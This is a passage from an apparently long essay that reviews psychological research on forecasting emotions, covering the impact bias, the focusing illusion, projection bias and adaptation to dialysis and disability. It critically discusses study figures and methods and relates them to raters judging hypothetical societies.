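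In a second study, 69 local college students and Stanford University alumni kept diaries for two weeks. Each morning they named the event they were least looking forward to and predicted how it would make them feel, on scales from 1 to 5. In the evening they reported how it had made them feel. They had overestimated their negative feelings by 0.16 points and underestimated their positive feelings by 0.15, although the errors for boredom and anxiety were about twice as large. They were fairly good at telling which events would be worse than usual. The sample was small, and each evening participants had to say whether the event had gone as they expected before they rated their feelings, which may have affected their ratings.

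Other research on familiar activities also finds little bias. In *"Worse than I anticipated" or "This isn't so bad"?*, people did not generally predict too high or too low when asked how they would feel while studying, and about two-thirds of their predictions were within half a point.

### When people expect too little

Some apparent underestimates are the impact bias in another form. Patel and Urry (2024) reviewed recent studies in *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* and found overestimates, underestimates and accurate predictions. In one of the studies, runners in a race underestimated how proud and confident they would feel and overestimated how nervous and frustrated they would be. Both errors come from expecting the race to be more unpleasant than it was. The diary keepers who expected too little pleasure from their worst event of the day made the same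 kind of mistake.

Predictions about talking to strangers are a more serious case, because people can get even the order of their options wrong. Nicholas Epley and Juliana Schroeder asked some Chicago train commuters to talk to a stranger, some to sit alone, and some to do as they normally did. Scientific American reported that those who talked had the most pleasant journeys and those who sat alone the least. A separate group, who only predicted how each journey would feel, expected talking to be the least enjoyable by far. According to Chicago Booth's *Nicholas Epley Partners With BBC to Replicate Groundbreaking Study*, commuters thought only about 40 per cent of strangers would be willing to talk, but everyone the participants approached was.

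In *Hello, stranger?* (2022), London commuters also had a better time when they talked, but they correctly expected to. They still tended to avoid conversation, so correctly predicting the pleasure wasn't enough to make them start one. The error in the level of feeling can also be large. In *The Zoom solution*, people who talked online with someone who held opposing views enjoyed it well over a standard deviation more than they had predicted, and found it much less stressful.

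Buechel, Morewedge and Zhang (2016), in *Impact bias or underestimation?*, suggest why people sometimes overestimate how strongly they will feel and sometimes underestimate it. In their account, people pay close attention to an event's size, duration, likelihood and distance when predicting how it will feel, but these facts affect them less when they live through it because they are absorbed in the experience. For example, someone imagining a $5 prize that she was almost certain to win expects to feel very little, because the prize is small and winning it is no surprise. When she wins, these facts matter less to her and she is pleased to have won.

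On this account, people should overestimate their feelings about large, long, unlikely or close events, and underestimate their feelings about small, short, expected or distant ones. The experiments in *Impact bias or underestimation?* fit this pattern. People underestimated their feelings about winning a smaller prize they expected to win, and overestimated their feelings about winning a larger one they didn't expect. They also underestimated the effect of a short unpleasant video about a distant event, and overestimated the effect of a long one about a near event.

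Moeck and colleagues used this theory to predict the errors in their diary study, but they assumed that a high probability leads people to overestimate, whereas in Buechel and colleagues' account it leads them to underestimate. So although the diary result matched Moeck and colleagues' prediction, it is not good evidence for the theory.

### Which version of the impact bias survives

People are often close when they predict how strongly they will feel about an event while thinking about it, and for small or expected events they may predict too little. The evidence that they exaggerate their future feelings, known as the impact bias, is strongest when they predict how much a major event will affect their general mood in the following weeks and months. Even there, the early studies probably overestimated the bias. Some of the gap in the housing lottery, for instance, may come from students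 misreading a question about their overall happiness. The exam study can't show how much, because it covered one exam and only a few days of feelings.

Misread questions are a flaw in psychologists' experiments, and they also introduce mistakes into the data when a developer collects judgments of societies A and B. A rater may answer by imagining how she would feel whenever she thought about having no job, and the developer may then treat her answer as a prediction of how an ordinary day in society A would feel. The exam study suggests that the developer can easily reduce this mistake by asking her first how she would feel about having no job and then how she would feel in general.

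## Giving too much weight to the feature in view

People in the 2016 election study expected the result to be on their minds more than it was. In *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, Schkade and Kahneman (1998) describe a similar error in judgments of whole lives, which they call the focusing illusion. Someone who imagines life as a lottery winner thinks about the money, because it sets the winner's life apart. The winner also thinks about it a great deal at first, but after a while mostly thinks about ordinary things like breakfast and gossip. The person imagining the winner's life gives the money far more attention than the winner does, and so expects it to make the winner happier than it does.

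### Attention as a weight

Suppose a person's satisfaction with life, S, is a weighted sum of her satisfaction with its parts, such as work, friends and climate:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is her satisfaction with one part of her life, and each w is how much that part counts when she judges her life as a whole. Someone predicting her satisfaction may give the parts different weights, v. Under the focusing illusion, v is larger than w for the feature the predictor is thinking about. If everything else in the prediction is right, the predicted difference in overall satisfaction between two lives is wrong by (v − w) × d, where d is the difference in satisfaction with that feature.

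For example, Maria is thinking of moving from Ohio to California. She correctly expects her satisfaction with the climate to rise by 3 points and her satisfaction with her social life to fall by 1, because she will leave her friends behind. Once she has settled in, climate will have a weight of 0.05 in her overall satisfaction and social life a weight of 0.35, so the move will change her overall satisfaction by 0.05 × 3 − 0.35 × 1 = −0.20. But while she is deciding, she is thinking about the weather and gives it a weight of 0.25, so she expects a gain of 0.25 × 3 − 0.35 × 1 = 0.40. She is wrong by 0.60 points and makes a move that leaves her less satisfied, even though she predicted both changes correctly.

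Maria could make this mistake even if she never got used to the sunshine. In her fifth year, she may enjoy it as much as ever but seldom think about it when she considers how her life is going.

The rater comparing societies A and B can make the same mistake. The descriptions she reads mention work and income, so she weighs those heavily and may forget about friends, sleep and health, which would matter to her in either society. Schkade and Kahneman warn that "Nothing that you focus on will make as much difference as you think", but they add in a footnote that the problem is less severe when the feature in focus is important, as having no job might be.

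### California and the Midwest

Schkade and Kahneman's study grew out of a question about how well people can predict the effect of climate change on future generations. They surveyed 1,993 students at two universities in the Midwest and two in Southern California. Some students rated their own satisfaction with life overall and with 11 aspects of it, on an 11-point scale from −5 to +5. Others predicted the ratings of a student who shared their values and interests but attended one of the other universities. The table gives California's advantage over the Midwest in points, adjusted for demographic differences.

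| Satisfaction with | Students rating their own lives | Predicted by Midwesterners | Predicted by Californians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life overall | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Overall climate | 2.35 | 3.12 | 2.45 |
| Winter weather | 4.03 | 4.42 | 3.07 |
| Cultural opportunities | 0.10 | 1.27 | 2.12 |
| Personal safety | 0.55 | −0.93 | −0.69 |

Students in the two regions were equally satisfied with their lives, but both groups expected Californians to be more satisfied. Winter seems to have counted for little when Midwesterners judged their lives as a whole. They had not got used to it, since they rated their winters about four points lower than Californians rated theirs.

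Overweighting the climate probably isn't the whole explanation, because the students also misjudged some specific aspects of life in California. They expected Californians to be much more satisfied with their cultural opportunities, but Californians were not. Schkade and Kahneman regard this as focusing too, since a resident of Los Angeles may visit its attractions only when friends come to stay. They also acknowledge a possible halo effect, in which students who already thought of Californians as happy rated other things about California more highly. A halo effect can't have affected every rating, though, because both groups thought California was less safe.

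Schkade and Kahneman looked for more direct signs that attention was responsible. Students rated the importance of climate-related aspects of life at 3.28 out of 5 for someone in the other region and 3.06 for someone in their own, a small but reliable difference. Controlling for predicted satisfaction with either winter weather or cultural opportunities also made the predicted advantage in overall satisfaction statistically undetectable. That fits the focusing illusion, but a halo effect could also explain it.

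Schkade and Kahneman told half of the students that the survey was about climate and wellbeing, but this had no effect on the importance they gave to climate. Comparing two places may draw attention to the weather in a way that naming the topic does not.

Like the breakup study, this one compared different people, which limits what it can show about moving. In the Midwest, 78 per cent of the students were white and 8 per cent were Asian American. In California, 25 per cent were white and 44 per cent were Asian American. The adjusted figures allow for this difference, and white students alone reported almost the same satisfaction in both regions (2.95 in the Midwest and 2.98 in California). But students partly choose where they study, and those who would have been most miserable in a Michigan winter may have gone elsewhere. Equal averages therefore don't show that a particular student would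 be just as satisfied after moving. A direct replication is also hard to find.

### Knowing someone, and being asked about dates

If people exaggerate the effect of a disability because they think only about the disability, those who have seen a disabled person's ordinary days should exaggerate less. Schkade and Kahneman asked 119 students how often paraplegics are in good and bad moods. Students who had never known a paraplegic estimated a bad mood 43 per cent of the time and a good mood 32 per cent. Students with a paraplegic friend or relative estimated a bad mood 20 per cent of the time and a good mood 53 per cent. The second group presumably knew more, but they may also have seen their friends or relatives mainly in cheerful company, and the study did not compare either group's estimates with paraplegics' own reports.

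Schkade and Kahneman also cite an experiment in which students reported how happy they were and how many dates they had been on in the past month. The correlation between the two answers was 0.12 when the happiness question came first and 0.66 when the dating question came first. *Would You Be Happier If You Were Richer?* (Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues, 2006) gives the first figure as −0.012, also close to zero. The experiment suggests that asking students about dating first can make them judge their whole lives largely by their love lives.

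Other evidence suggests that such large effects are unusual. A 2005 meta-analysis by Schimmack and Oishi, cited by the blog Replication Index, found that earlier questions had only a small and inconsistent effect on reports of wellbeing. *The Short-Term Stability of Life Satisfaction Judgments* found that information people had been thinking about during an interview had little effect on how they rated their lives at the end of it. So an earlier question probably does little to change how people judge their own lives. This is a weaker reason to doubt the California result, which is about people misjudging lives they do not live.

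### Football and the rest of the week

In *Focalism*, Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000) studied the same error in predictions about single events and found a way to reduce it. About two months before a football game, 27 fans at the University of Virginia predicted how happy they would be on the days after a win and after a loss. Some of them first did an exercise that seemed to belong to another study, in which they estimated how much time they would spend on ten activities, such as going to class and seeing friends, on a day shortly after the game. They then wrote down what they expected to do in each hour of that day.

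Virginia won. On a 9-point scale, fans who had not done the exercise had expected to be 1.43 points happier the next day than when they made their predictions, but they were 0.14 points less happy. Fans who had done it had expected a rise of only 0.08 points and were 0.54 points less happy. The average error was 1.57 points without the exercise and 0.62 with it. With so few fans, the direct test of whether the errors differed was inconclusive (p = .10), but a test of the specific pattern Wilson and colleagues had predicted was significant.

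In a larger group of 88 fans, those who did the exercise also predicted milder feelings in the days after a game and expected to think about the game less. The second prediction was right, judging by a later season in which Wilson and colleagues asked students what they had been thinking about on the Monday or Tuesday after a game. Only 3 of the 283 thoughts the students listed were about the game.

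The exercise could work by reminding people that other things will distract them, or by making them expect their feelings about those things to cancel out the joy or disappointment. To find out which, Wilson and colleagues asked 73 students how they would feel after an imagined space accident that killed several astronauts. Thinking beforehand about neutral activities, such as cooking, moderated their predictions about as much as thinking about a mixture of pleasant, unpleasant and neutral ones. Neutral activities are unlikely to cancel out grief, so distraction is the better explanation.

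Wilson and colleagues also anticipated the objection that people misread questions about their general happiness. They asked 15 students how often they would be in good and bad moods after a win, a question that is harder to misread. The students still expected to be in good moods more often, and bad moods less often, than they later reported.

The exercise pushes every prediction towards no change. That helps with a football game, which has almost no effect on fans' happiness by Monday, but it could make people underestimate an event with lasting effects. Wilson and colleagues doubted that the exercise would correct predictions about something as serious as paralysis, and similar exercises later failed to correct predictions about disability.

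They also suspected that people focus too narrowly more often when they think about the distant future. In an earlier study by Liberman and Trope, people allowed for how busy they would be when estimating how they would spend the following week, but less so when estimating a week a year away. Society A would be even harder to imagine than a distant week, because the rater doesn't know what people there do on a Monday, while a student can fill in the hours of a Monday in November from her timetable.

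### Income

Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues asked working women how much of the previous day they had spent in a bad mood. They also asked women in the same survey to predict how much time people in various circumstances spent in one.

| Circumstances | Reported time in a bad mood | Predicted time in a bad mood |
|---|---|---|
| Household income under $20,000 | 32.0% | 57.7% |
| Household income over $100,000 | 19.8% | 25.7% |
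| Woman over 40, alone | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Woman over 40, married | 23.1% | 27.9% |
| Closely supervised at work | 36.5% | 64.3% |
| Not closely supervised | 19.1% | 22.3% |
| No health insurance | 26.6% | 49.7% |
| Excellent benefits | 22.2% | 19.2% |

The women exaggerated all four differences. For example, they expected income to make a difference of 32 percentage points, but the reported difference was about 12. Nearly all of the error was in their predictions about the worse circumstances. If they had only been giving income too much weight, they would also have underestimated how often the rich were in a bad mood, but they overestimated it. The women may have failed to foresee both how people cope with hardship and how little people think about it.

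The abstract of *Would You Be Happier If You Were Richer?* calls the belief that high income goes with good mood "widespread but mostly illusory". That is strong wording for a gap of 12 percentage points between two income groups, although each group had only about 60 women. Better evidence for the abstract's claim comes from a separate survey of 745 women in Ohio, whose household income correlated 0.32 with their life satisfaction but only 0.06 with how happy they had felt on average during the previous day.

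Kahneman and colleagues suggest that a question about life satisfaction may itself cause a focusing illusion, because it prompts people to compare themselves with others. If so, even people's reports about their own lives give some features more weight than they have in everyday experience. This also complicates the California result, because mild winters may make Californians' days a little more pleasant without affecting how they answer a question about life as a whole.

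People who imagine being rich may also be wrong about how they would spend their time. They picture playing golf or watching a large television, but men with family incomes above $100,000 spent only about 20 per cent of their waking time on passive leisure such as watching television, compared with about 35 per cent for men with incomes below $20,000. The richer men spent more of their time working and commuting, which people enjoy less. Correcting the weights in the weighted sum would not remove this mistake, because it is about what the parts of a richer life would be like.

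### What people expect from a raise

Money seems to have a lasting effect on life satisfaction. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini found that large prizes in Swedish lotteries left winners more satisfied with their lives 5 to 22 years later, with no sign that the effect was disappearing. Before this evidence, in 2006, Kahneman and colleagues thought that a rise in income had a mostly temporary effect. Even if the effect lasts, people could still be wrong about how large it is.

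In *Is Money Overrated?*, Perez-Truglia and Macedo Rubião (2026) tested this in an experiment whose plan they registered before collecting the data. They recruited 3,002 Americans online and analysed answers from 2,775. On average, participants expected a 20 per cent rise in their own income to increase their life satisfaction by 6.80 points out of 100, and the same rise to add 5.20 points for an average person. They gave these answers even though they had just read that getting married is associated with an increase of 4.6 points. Perez-Truglia and Macedo Rubião used a large US survey and the lottery study to estimate the true average effect of such a rise at about 1 point.

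A random half of the participants then read a summary of the evidence. Afterwards they expected a gain of 4.23 points for themselves, while those who had not read it expected 6.95. About a third of this difference remained a month later. The summary also made people slightly less willing to choose a job with 20 per cent more pay and 20 per cent longer hours. The average fell from 2.45 to 2.36 on a scale from 1 to 4, where 4 meant definitely choosing that job. The effect was similar in size when people said what they would choose in a real decision they were facing, but it could have been due to chance.

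The comparison with 1 point probably overstates the error. The participants predicted their satisfaction over the next 12 months, whereas the lottery study measured it at least five years after the win. If a raise feels best in the first year, some of the apparent exaggeration may be a correct prediction of that year. The study also did not follow anyone who received a raise. And an average effect of 1 point doesn't rule out a much larger one for someone struggling to pay rent.

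Perez-Truglia and Macedo Rubião offer an explanation other than attention. In their model, people remember how good a raise felt at first but don't allow for the feeling fading as they get used to the money. Because people have more direct experience of their own raises than of other people's, the model predicts that they will exaggerate the effect of a raise more for themselves than for others, and they did. But the experiment did not test the model against the focusing illusion, and asking people about a raise makes them think about money. The two explanations suggest different remedies. Reminding someone of the rest of her life would help if she is thinking only about the money, but if she expects the first month's excitement to last, she needs to know how she will feel in the third year.

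## Expecting future tastes to resemble present ones

Someone who expects the excitement of a raise to last is judging her future feelings by her present ones. Loewenstein and colleagues call this projection bias, the tendency to expect future tastes to resemble present ones more than they will. They argue that people usually know which way their tastes will change but underestimate how much. Someone who shops for dinner right after a large lunch knows she will be hungry again, but she still buys too little food.

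They express the idea in a formula:

ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α) u(c, s) + α u(c, s′)

Here c is what the person will consume or live through, such as a snack or a long illness. Her present state is s′, which covers anything about her that affects her tastes, such as how hungry she is or what income she is used to. Her state when the time comes is s. How much she will enjoy c is u(c, s), how much she would enjoy it in her present state is u(c, s′), and how much she predicts she will enjoy it is ũ(c, s | s′). The size of the bias is α, which ranges from 0, where she predicts correctly, to 1, where she assumes that her tastes won't change at all.

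Suppose a woman's enjoyment of crisps is 8 out of 10 when she is hungry and 3 when she is full. She is hungry now and is choosing a snack to eat after lunch next week, when she will be full. If α is 0.4, she predicts that her enjoyment of the crisps will be 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 8 = 5. If she correctly predicts that her enjoyment of an apple would be 4, she orders the crisps. Her actual enjoyment of them is 3, so she would have been happier with the apple.

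This mistake differs from the focusing illusion. Someone could think carefully about their whole day next week and still choose wrongly, because they would be imagining it with today's appetite.

### Choosing next week's snack

The example simplifies an experiment that Read and van Leeuwen report in *Predicting Hunger* (1998). They offered free snacks to 200 employees of banks, shops and other workplaces in Amsterdam. Each person chose a snack to receive a week later, either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, when most people would be hungry. Half made this choice just after lunch and half late in the afternoon, so there were four groups of 50. The healthy snacks were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were crisps, coated nuts and chocolate bars. The table gives the share of each group that chose an unhealthy snack.

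| | Will be hungry next week | Will be full next week |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

Both groups took their future hunger into account, choosing more unhealthy snacks for an afternoon when they would be hungry than for after lunch. But their present hunger also affected their choices, even though it would not affect what they wanted in a week.

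The table gives a rough estimate of α. Under the formula, people make no error if their state next week will be the same as their state now, so Loewenstein and colleagues suggest treating the 78 and the 26 per cent as true preferences. The full effect of hunger is then 52 percentage points. Hungry people choosing for after lunch should have been at 26 per cent but were at 42, an error of 16 points out of 52, which makes α about 0.31. Full people choosing for a hungry afternoon should have been at 78 per cent but were at 56, an error of 22 points out of 52, which makes α about 0.42.

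The difference between 0.31 and 0.42 could easily be due to chance. The percentages are also slightly uncertain, because the counts that Read and van Leeuwen give elsewhere imply 44 and 54 per cent rather than 42 and 56. Those figures would raise the two estimates to 0.35 and 0.46.

A bigger problem is that α describes utility, while these figures are based on the shares of people who chose each snack. Someone chooses crisps whether she likes them slightly more than an apple or far more. If many people are close to indifferent, a small change in how much they like crisps can change the share a lot, and if few are, a large change may hardly affect it. So 0.31 and 0.42 would equal α only if the shares rose in proportion to utility, and the experiment doesn't show that they do.

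It's also doubtful that the 78 and 26 per cent reflect true preferences. Read and van Leeuwen came back a week later and let everyone choose again. In each group, between 62 and 82 per cent of the people who had chosen fruit switched to an unhealthy snack, while almost nobody switched the other way. Even people who had been hungry both times switched, and they could hardly have misjudged their future appetite, because they had felt the same appetite when they first chose. Read and van Leeuwen think these people knew what they would want and were trying to impose self-control on their future selves. If the choices people made on the day are their true preferences instead, the formula can't explain the results by itself, because all four groups chose fewer unhealthy snacks in advance than they took on the day.

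The experiment still shows that present hunger, an everyday feeling, affects choices for next week. In another study that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, Gilbert, Gill and Wilson asked some shoppers to eat a muffin before they went round a supermarket. Items not on their shopping lists made up 34 per cent of what they bought, compared with 51 per cent for shoppers who had no muffin. People may know they buy too much when they are hungry and still do it, because each time the food looks like something they will want later.

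### Buying a coat on a cold day

Projection bias should matter more when someone buys something that lasts. Suppose a coat will be worth an average of $2 a day to a buyer over 100 days, or $200 in total. On an icy morning, the coat would be worth $4 to her that day. If α is 0.5, she expects it to be worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = $3 a day from then on, so she pays $250 for it and loses $50. On a mild day, when the coat would be worth nothing to her, she expects only $1 a day and turns it down at $150, missing a gain of $50.

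The two mistakes would balance if she had only one chance to buy. But she can come back to the shop many times, and returning a coat is more trouble than buying one. Loewenstein and colleagues show that people with projection bias therefore tend to buy too many durable goods.

Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, tested this idea with records of orders for cold-weather clothing. They estimated that customers were 3.95 per cent more likely to return an item if the temperature on the day they ordered it was 30°F lower. Cold weather on the order day should not make a buyer who predicted her tastes correctly more likely to return a coat. It might even make her less likely to, since cold days tend to come together and she would soon use the coat. The effect on returns is small, but when Conlin and colleagues fitted the formula to the orders, they got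 an α of about 0.5, which means these customers' predictions were roughly halfway between their present and future tastes.

The returns could have other explanations. Cold weather may bring in customers who only half want a coat and would be more likely to return one whatever the weather. Or buyers may have predicted their tastes correctly but misjudged the weather, assuming on a freezing day that the whole winter would be freezing. This second explanation is hard to separate from projection bias using the catalog records, because both would lead people to order coats on cold days and regret it later.

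In *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases*, Busse, Pope and colleagues (2015) examined more than 40 million vehicle transactions and found that the weather at the time of purchase strongly affected whether people chose a convertible or a four-wheel drive. Some of this could be sensible. A person who has already decided on a convertible may wait for a sunny day to test-drive one, and someone whose old car got stuck in the snow has learned something about what she needs. But Busse and colleagues concluded that such explanations could not account for the whole effect.

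They were less sure which mistake the buyers were making. On a warm day, a buyer may enjoy the thought of an open roof and expect to enjoy it as much in February, which is projection bias. Or the sunshine may draw her attention to the roof, so that she gives it too much weight against the price and the size of the boot, which would be closer to the focusing illusion. In both cases she picks a different car than she would have in the rain, although she will own it in all weathers.

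### Tired people and fresh people

Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch (2021) found that people may be worse at predicting how others would feel than at predicting their own feelings, even though they can see that the other person's situation is different from theirs. The paper was titled *An Experiment on Interpersonal Projection Bias* and later published as *Failures in Forecasting*.

They recruited 1,566 people online to count how often a certain symbol appeared in grids of 150 characters, a tedious job that took about 75 seconds per grid. One group, the workers, did either 5 grids or 20, and then said how many more they would do for a bonus. As one would expect, workers who had done 20 were willing to do fewer. A second group, the predictors, did the same job and then guessed how many more grids the workers had agreed to do, earning more if their guesses were accurate.

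On average, predictors guessed correctly when they had done as many grids as the workers they were guessing about. Fresh predictors overestimated how much tired workers would do by about 50 per cent, and tired predictors underestimated how much fresh workers would do by about 21 per cent.

Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch attribute about half of the 50 per cent error to uncertainty rather than projection bias, because a predictor who has done only 5 grids doesn't yet know how dull the twentieth will be. The 21 per cent error is harder to explain this way, because the tired predictors had been fresh themselves less than half an hour earlier. Some predictors guessed about fresh workers twice, after 5 grids and again after 20. Their first guesses were accurate on average, but when they were tired they guessed about 19 per cent lower, so their predictions about other people got worse even though they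 had more experience of the job.

Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch also asked some fresh workers how much work they themselves would be willing to do once they were tired. These workers overestimated by about 30 per cent, while fresh workers predicting for other people overestimated by 50 per cent. This suggests that people project their present state onto others more than onto their own future selves.

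That doesn't hold for every kind of forecast, since people in the experiment on raises exaggerated more about themselves than about others. A developer therefore can't count on getting a more accurate answer by asking a rater how most people would feel in society A instead of how she herself would feel.

Mistaken forecasts of tiredness sometimes do no harm. Kaufmann (2021), in *Projection Bias in Effort Choices*, gives the example of Anna, a student who has an exam tomorrow. Each hour of study is worth 3 points to her. After e hours, the unpleasantness of continuing is e points an hour, so she should stop after 3 hours. Before she starts, she is fresh, and with an α of 0.5 she expects the unpleasantness after e hours to be only half of what it will be. She therefore plans to study for 6 hours. After 2 hours she is more tired and cuts the plan to 4. She then stops after 3 hours, which is the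 right time.

Anna ends up working the right amount because she can keep revising her plan. If she had promised a friend that morning to work on a joint project for 6 hours, she would have had to work twice as long as was good for her. Her mistaken forecast harms her only if she has to commit to it in advance. A rater's judgment of society A is more like the promise, because the rater gives it once, before having lived there.

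### Tastes that change over years

The formula also applies to changes slower than hunger and tiredness. Loewenstein and colleagues work out in detail how it applies to getting used to a standard of living. Suppose a woman's enjoyment of her spending depends on how far it exceeds what she is used to. She is used to $2,000 a month and is about to start spending $3,000. At first she will enjoy the extra $1,000, but after a few years she will be used to it and the extra enjoyment will be gone. If α is 0.4, she expects the extra enjoyment to shrink only to the equivalent of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1,000 = $400 a month, and to stay there.

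She also underestimates how much it would hurt to go back. Once she is used to $3,000, returning to $2,000 will feel like a loss of $1,000, but she now expects it to feel like a loss of only $600. Loewenstein and colleagues show that people like her will spend too much early in life. As they get used to spending more, they will probably also save less than they had planned. They may decide to work longer too, although Loewenstein and colleagues note some evidence that people predict their retirement dates fairly well.

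In this example the woman's income changes and her tastes follow. People's personalities and values also change over the years for many reasons, and people may underestimate these changes too. In 2013 Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson published a study of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Participants described their current personality, values or preferences. Some also described what these had been ten years earlier, while others predicted what they would be in ten years. Both young and old people predicted less change over the next decade than people ten years older reported for the last one. Quoidbach and colleagues called this the end-of-history illusion, because people seemed to think they had only recently become who they would always be.

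They also asked people how much they would pay for concerts. The average answer was $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago play now.

The method has an obvious weakness because it compares predictions with memories, and people may exaggerate how much they have changed, perhaps because they like to think they have improved. The predictions could then be right and the memories wrong. Quoidbach and colleagues tried to rule this out using a survey that had measured the personalities of several thousand Americans twice, about ten years apart. The survey showed about as much change as their own participants remembered, and more than those participants predicted. But this check covered only personality, and people answer the same questionnaire slightly differently on different days, so two sets of answers ten years apart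 will show some change even in a person who hasn't changed.

Another objection is that someone can expect to change without knowing in which direction. Suppose a man knows that his score for how much he values tradition is equally likely to rise or fall by one point over the next ten years. His best single guess for his future score is his present one. Ten years later, he reports a change of one point. Quoidbach and colleagues measured the size of changes and ignored their direction, so they would count him as having predicted no change and experienced some, even though he made no mistake.

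The concert question is less open to this objection. Someone's favourite band can't become more of a favourite, so if her tastes change, she should expect to like it less. But the answers were hypothetical, and a question about one band is weak evidence about values. The illusion is probably real for some tastes, but the study doesn't show how large it is for the deeper values that would affect how someone judges a society.

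### When people get the direction wrong

Loewenstein and colleagues wrote in 2003 that virtually all the evidence they knew of was consistent with projection bias. The one possible exception they mentioned was noise. Some studies have found that people don't get used to living with noise and may become more irritated by it over time, even though people seem to expect to adapt.

The formula can't produce this mistake. Because α is between 0 and 1, the prediction always falls between how the person would feel in her present state and how she will feel in the future one. Suppose a woman rates her annoyance at the noise of a new road as 5 out of 10 in the first week. She predicts that it will fall to 3 after a year, but it rises to 6. No value of α gives 3, because the formula only allows predictions between 5 and 6 here.

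Noise is probably not the only exception. In Kahneman and Snell's study of yogurt and music, some people expected to tire of something they came to like more. Read and van Leeuwen also mention a 1995 experiment by Read and Loewenstein, in which people choosing several snacks in advance wanted more variety than they did when they came to eat them. In both studies, people seem to have expected to tire of things faster than they did, so they predicted too much change instead of too little. They may have been relying on a general belief that repetition is boring, much as people who move next to a busy road may believe that one can get used to anything.

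So even the formula's basic assumption, that people know which way their tastes will change, holds for some changes and fails for others. It seems safest for states that people pass in and out of all the time, such as hunger. Even there the size of the bias can vary, and Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge that a single α is too simple. They point out that a person who is neither thirsty nor addicted to cocaine can probably imagine thirst much better than addiction. They also allow that someone who is full may predict well what she will want when hungry, even if she predicts badly when hungry what she will want when full.

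A person predicting how she will feel about a slow change she has never been through has to rely on a theory about what people get used to, and the theory may be wrong. If a developer adjusted forecasts about noise on the assumption that people always underestimate how much they will adapt, the forecasts would become less accurate.

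## Failing to foresee adaptation to illness and disability

Psychologists have studied adaptation to illness more than most other slow changes, partly because health services need to know how bad each illness is. A service that can't afford every treatment has to compare treatments as different as a hip replacement and a cancer drug. Many services do this by counting quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). *Evaluating the "Disability Paradox" in Conjunction with Resource Allocation* (Brazier, 2005) describes QALYs as important in judging whether a treatment is worth its cost. A year in full health counts as 1, a year in a state as bad as death counts as 0, and a year with an illness usually falls in between.

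The numbers for each illness often come from members of the public who have never had it. These people are in much the same position as the rater judging society A, except that researchers can compare their answers with those of people who have the illness. In 1978 Sackett and Torrance found that the public rated the quality of life on dialysis at 0.39, while dialysis patients rated their own at 0.56.

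That difference could change which treatments a health service pays for. A treatment that keeps a patient alive on dialysis for ten more years adds 3.9 QALYs by the public's rating and 5.6 by the patients'. Curing someone who would otherwise spend ten years on dialysis adds 6.1 QALYs by the public's rating and 4.4 by the patients'. So if the public is too gloomy about dialysis, a service that uses the public's ratings will undervalue keeping these patients alive and overvalue curing them.

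### Kidney patients before and after a transplant

Sackett and Torrance compared different people, but Jepson, Loewenstein and Ubel followed the same people over time. As Loewenstein and colleagues describe the study, people waiting for a kidney transplant predicted their quality of life a year later, with and without a transplant. Those who got one later reported a lower quality of life than they had predicted, and those who didn't reported a higher one.

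The first error may be partly about medicine, since a patient who overestimates how much the operation will improve her health will be disappointed even if she predicts perfectly how good health would feel. Ignorance of kidney disease can't explain the second error, because these people already had it.

*Affective forecasting*, Coleman's (2022) review for the Happier Lives Institute, gives figures from a study of transplant patients by Smith and colleagues. The patients expected their quality of life to rise by about 25 points out of 100 in the year after the operation. It rose by 15, which was still a large benefit. Afterwards they remembered their life before the transplant as much worse than they had rated it at the time, which would have made their mistake hard to notice.

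### Measuring mood as it happens

A patient could rate her quality of life highly and still spend much of the day miserable. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues therefore measured mood from moment to moment in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (2005). They recruited 49 patients on haemodialysis, in which a machine filters the blood for about three hours, usually three times a week. They matched each patient with a healthy person of the same sex and race and similar age and education.

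For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random times, and rated the mood they had been in just before each beep. At the end of the week, both groups read a description of life on dialysis and estimated what their mood would be if they lived that way. The patients also estimated what it would be if they had never had kidney disease.

| Average mood, from −2 (very unpleasant) to +2 (very pleasant) | Dialysis patients | Healthy people |
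|---|---|---|
| Reported in the moment | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Estimated for their own typical week | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Estimated for the life described | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Estimated if they had never had kidney disease | 1.16 | Not asked |

The patients' mood was only slightly lower than the healthy people's, and the difference could be due to chance. Healthy people expected dialysis to lower their mood by more than a point. On average, they predicted an unpleasant mood when the patients' was pleasant, and people rarely make this kind of error about whether a feeling will be pleasant or unpleasant.

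Riis and colleagues asked most of the healthy people to imagine having been on dialysis for at least a year, so they weren't meant to picture the frightening first weeks. The description doesn't seem to have been too bleak either, because the patients' estimates for it closely matched their estimates for their own typical week.

The patients mistakenly thought they would have been much happier without kidney disease. The mood they predicted was well above the healthy people's actual mood. People evidently don't learn how far they have adapted to an illness by living with it. Riis and colleagues suggest that patients may imagine the joy of getting well and assume that people who have always been healthy feel it all the time.

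Riis and colleagues found no sign that patients exaggerate how happy they are, which is another possible explanation for the gap in quality-of-life ratings. Patients' later estimates of their mood over the week matched the moods they had reported during it. Healthy people, however, remembered their week as 0.23 points worse than it had been. If they underestimate their own mood, they may also underestimate other people's, but the effect is too small to explain most of the error.

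Only 35 per cent of the eligible patients agreed to take part. This probably didn't distort the result much, since patients who declined but filled in a questionnaire reported a similar mood. A more serious limitation is that nobody had measured the patients' mood before they fell ill, so the study can't show how far it dropped or how long it took to recover. The patients may also have used the mood scale differently from the healthy people.

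### Conditions that people adapt to less

Surveys that return to the same people every year can show how they felt before they became disabled. Richard Lucas used two such surveys. In the larger, he followed 679 people for an average of about seven years before and seven years after the start of a long-term disability, and found lasting declines in wellbeing. In *Does Happiness Adapt?*, Oswald and Powdthavee (2007) estimated that people regain about 30 to 50 per cent of the wellbeing they first lose, depending on how severe the disability is.

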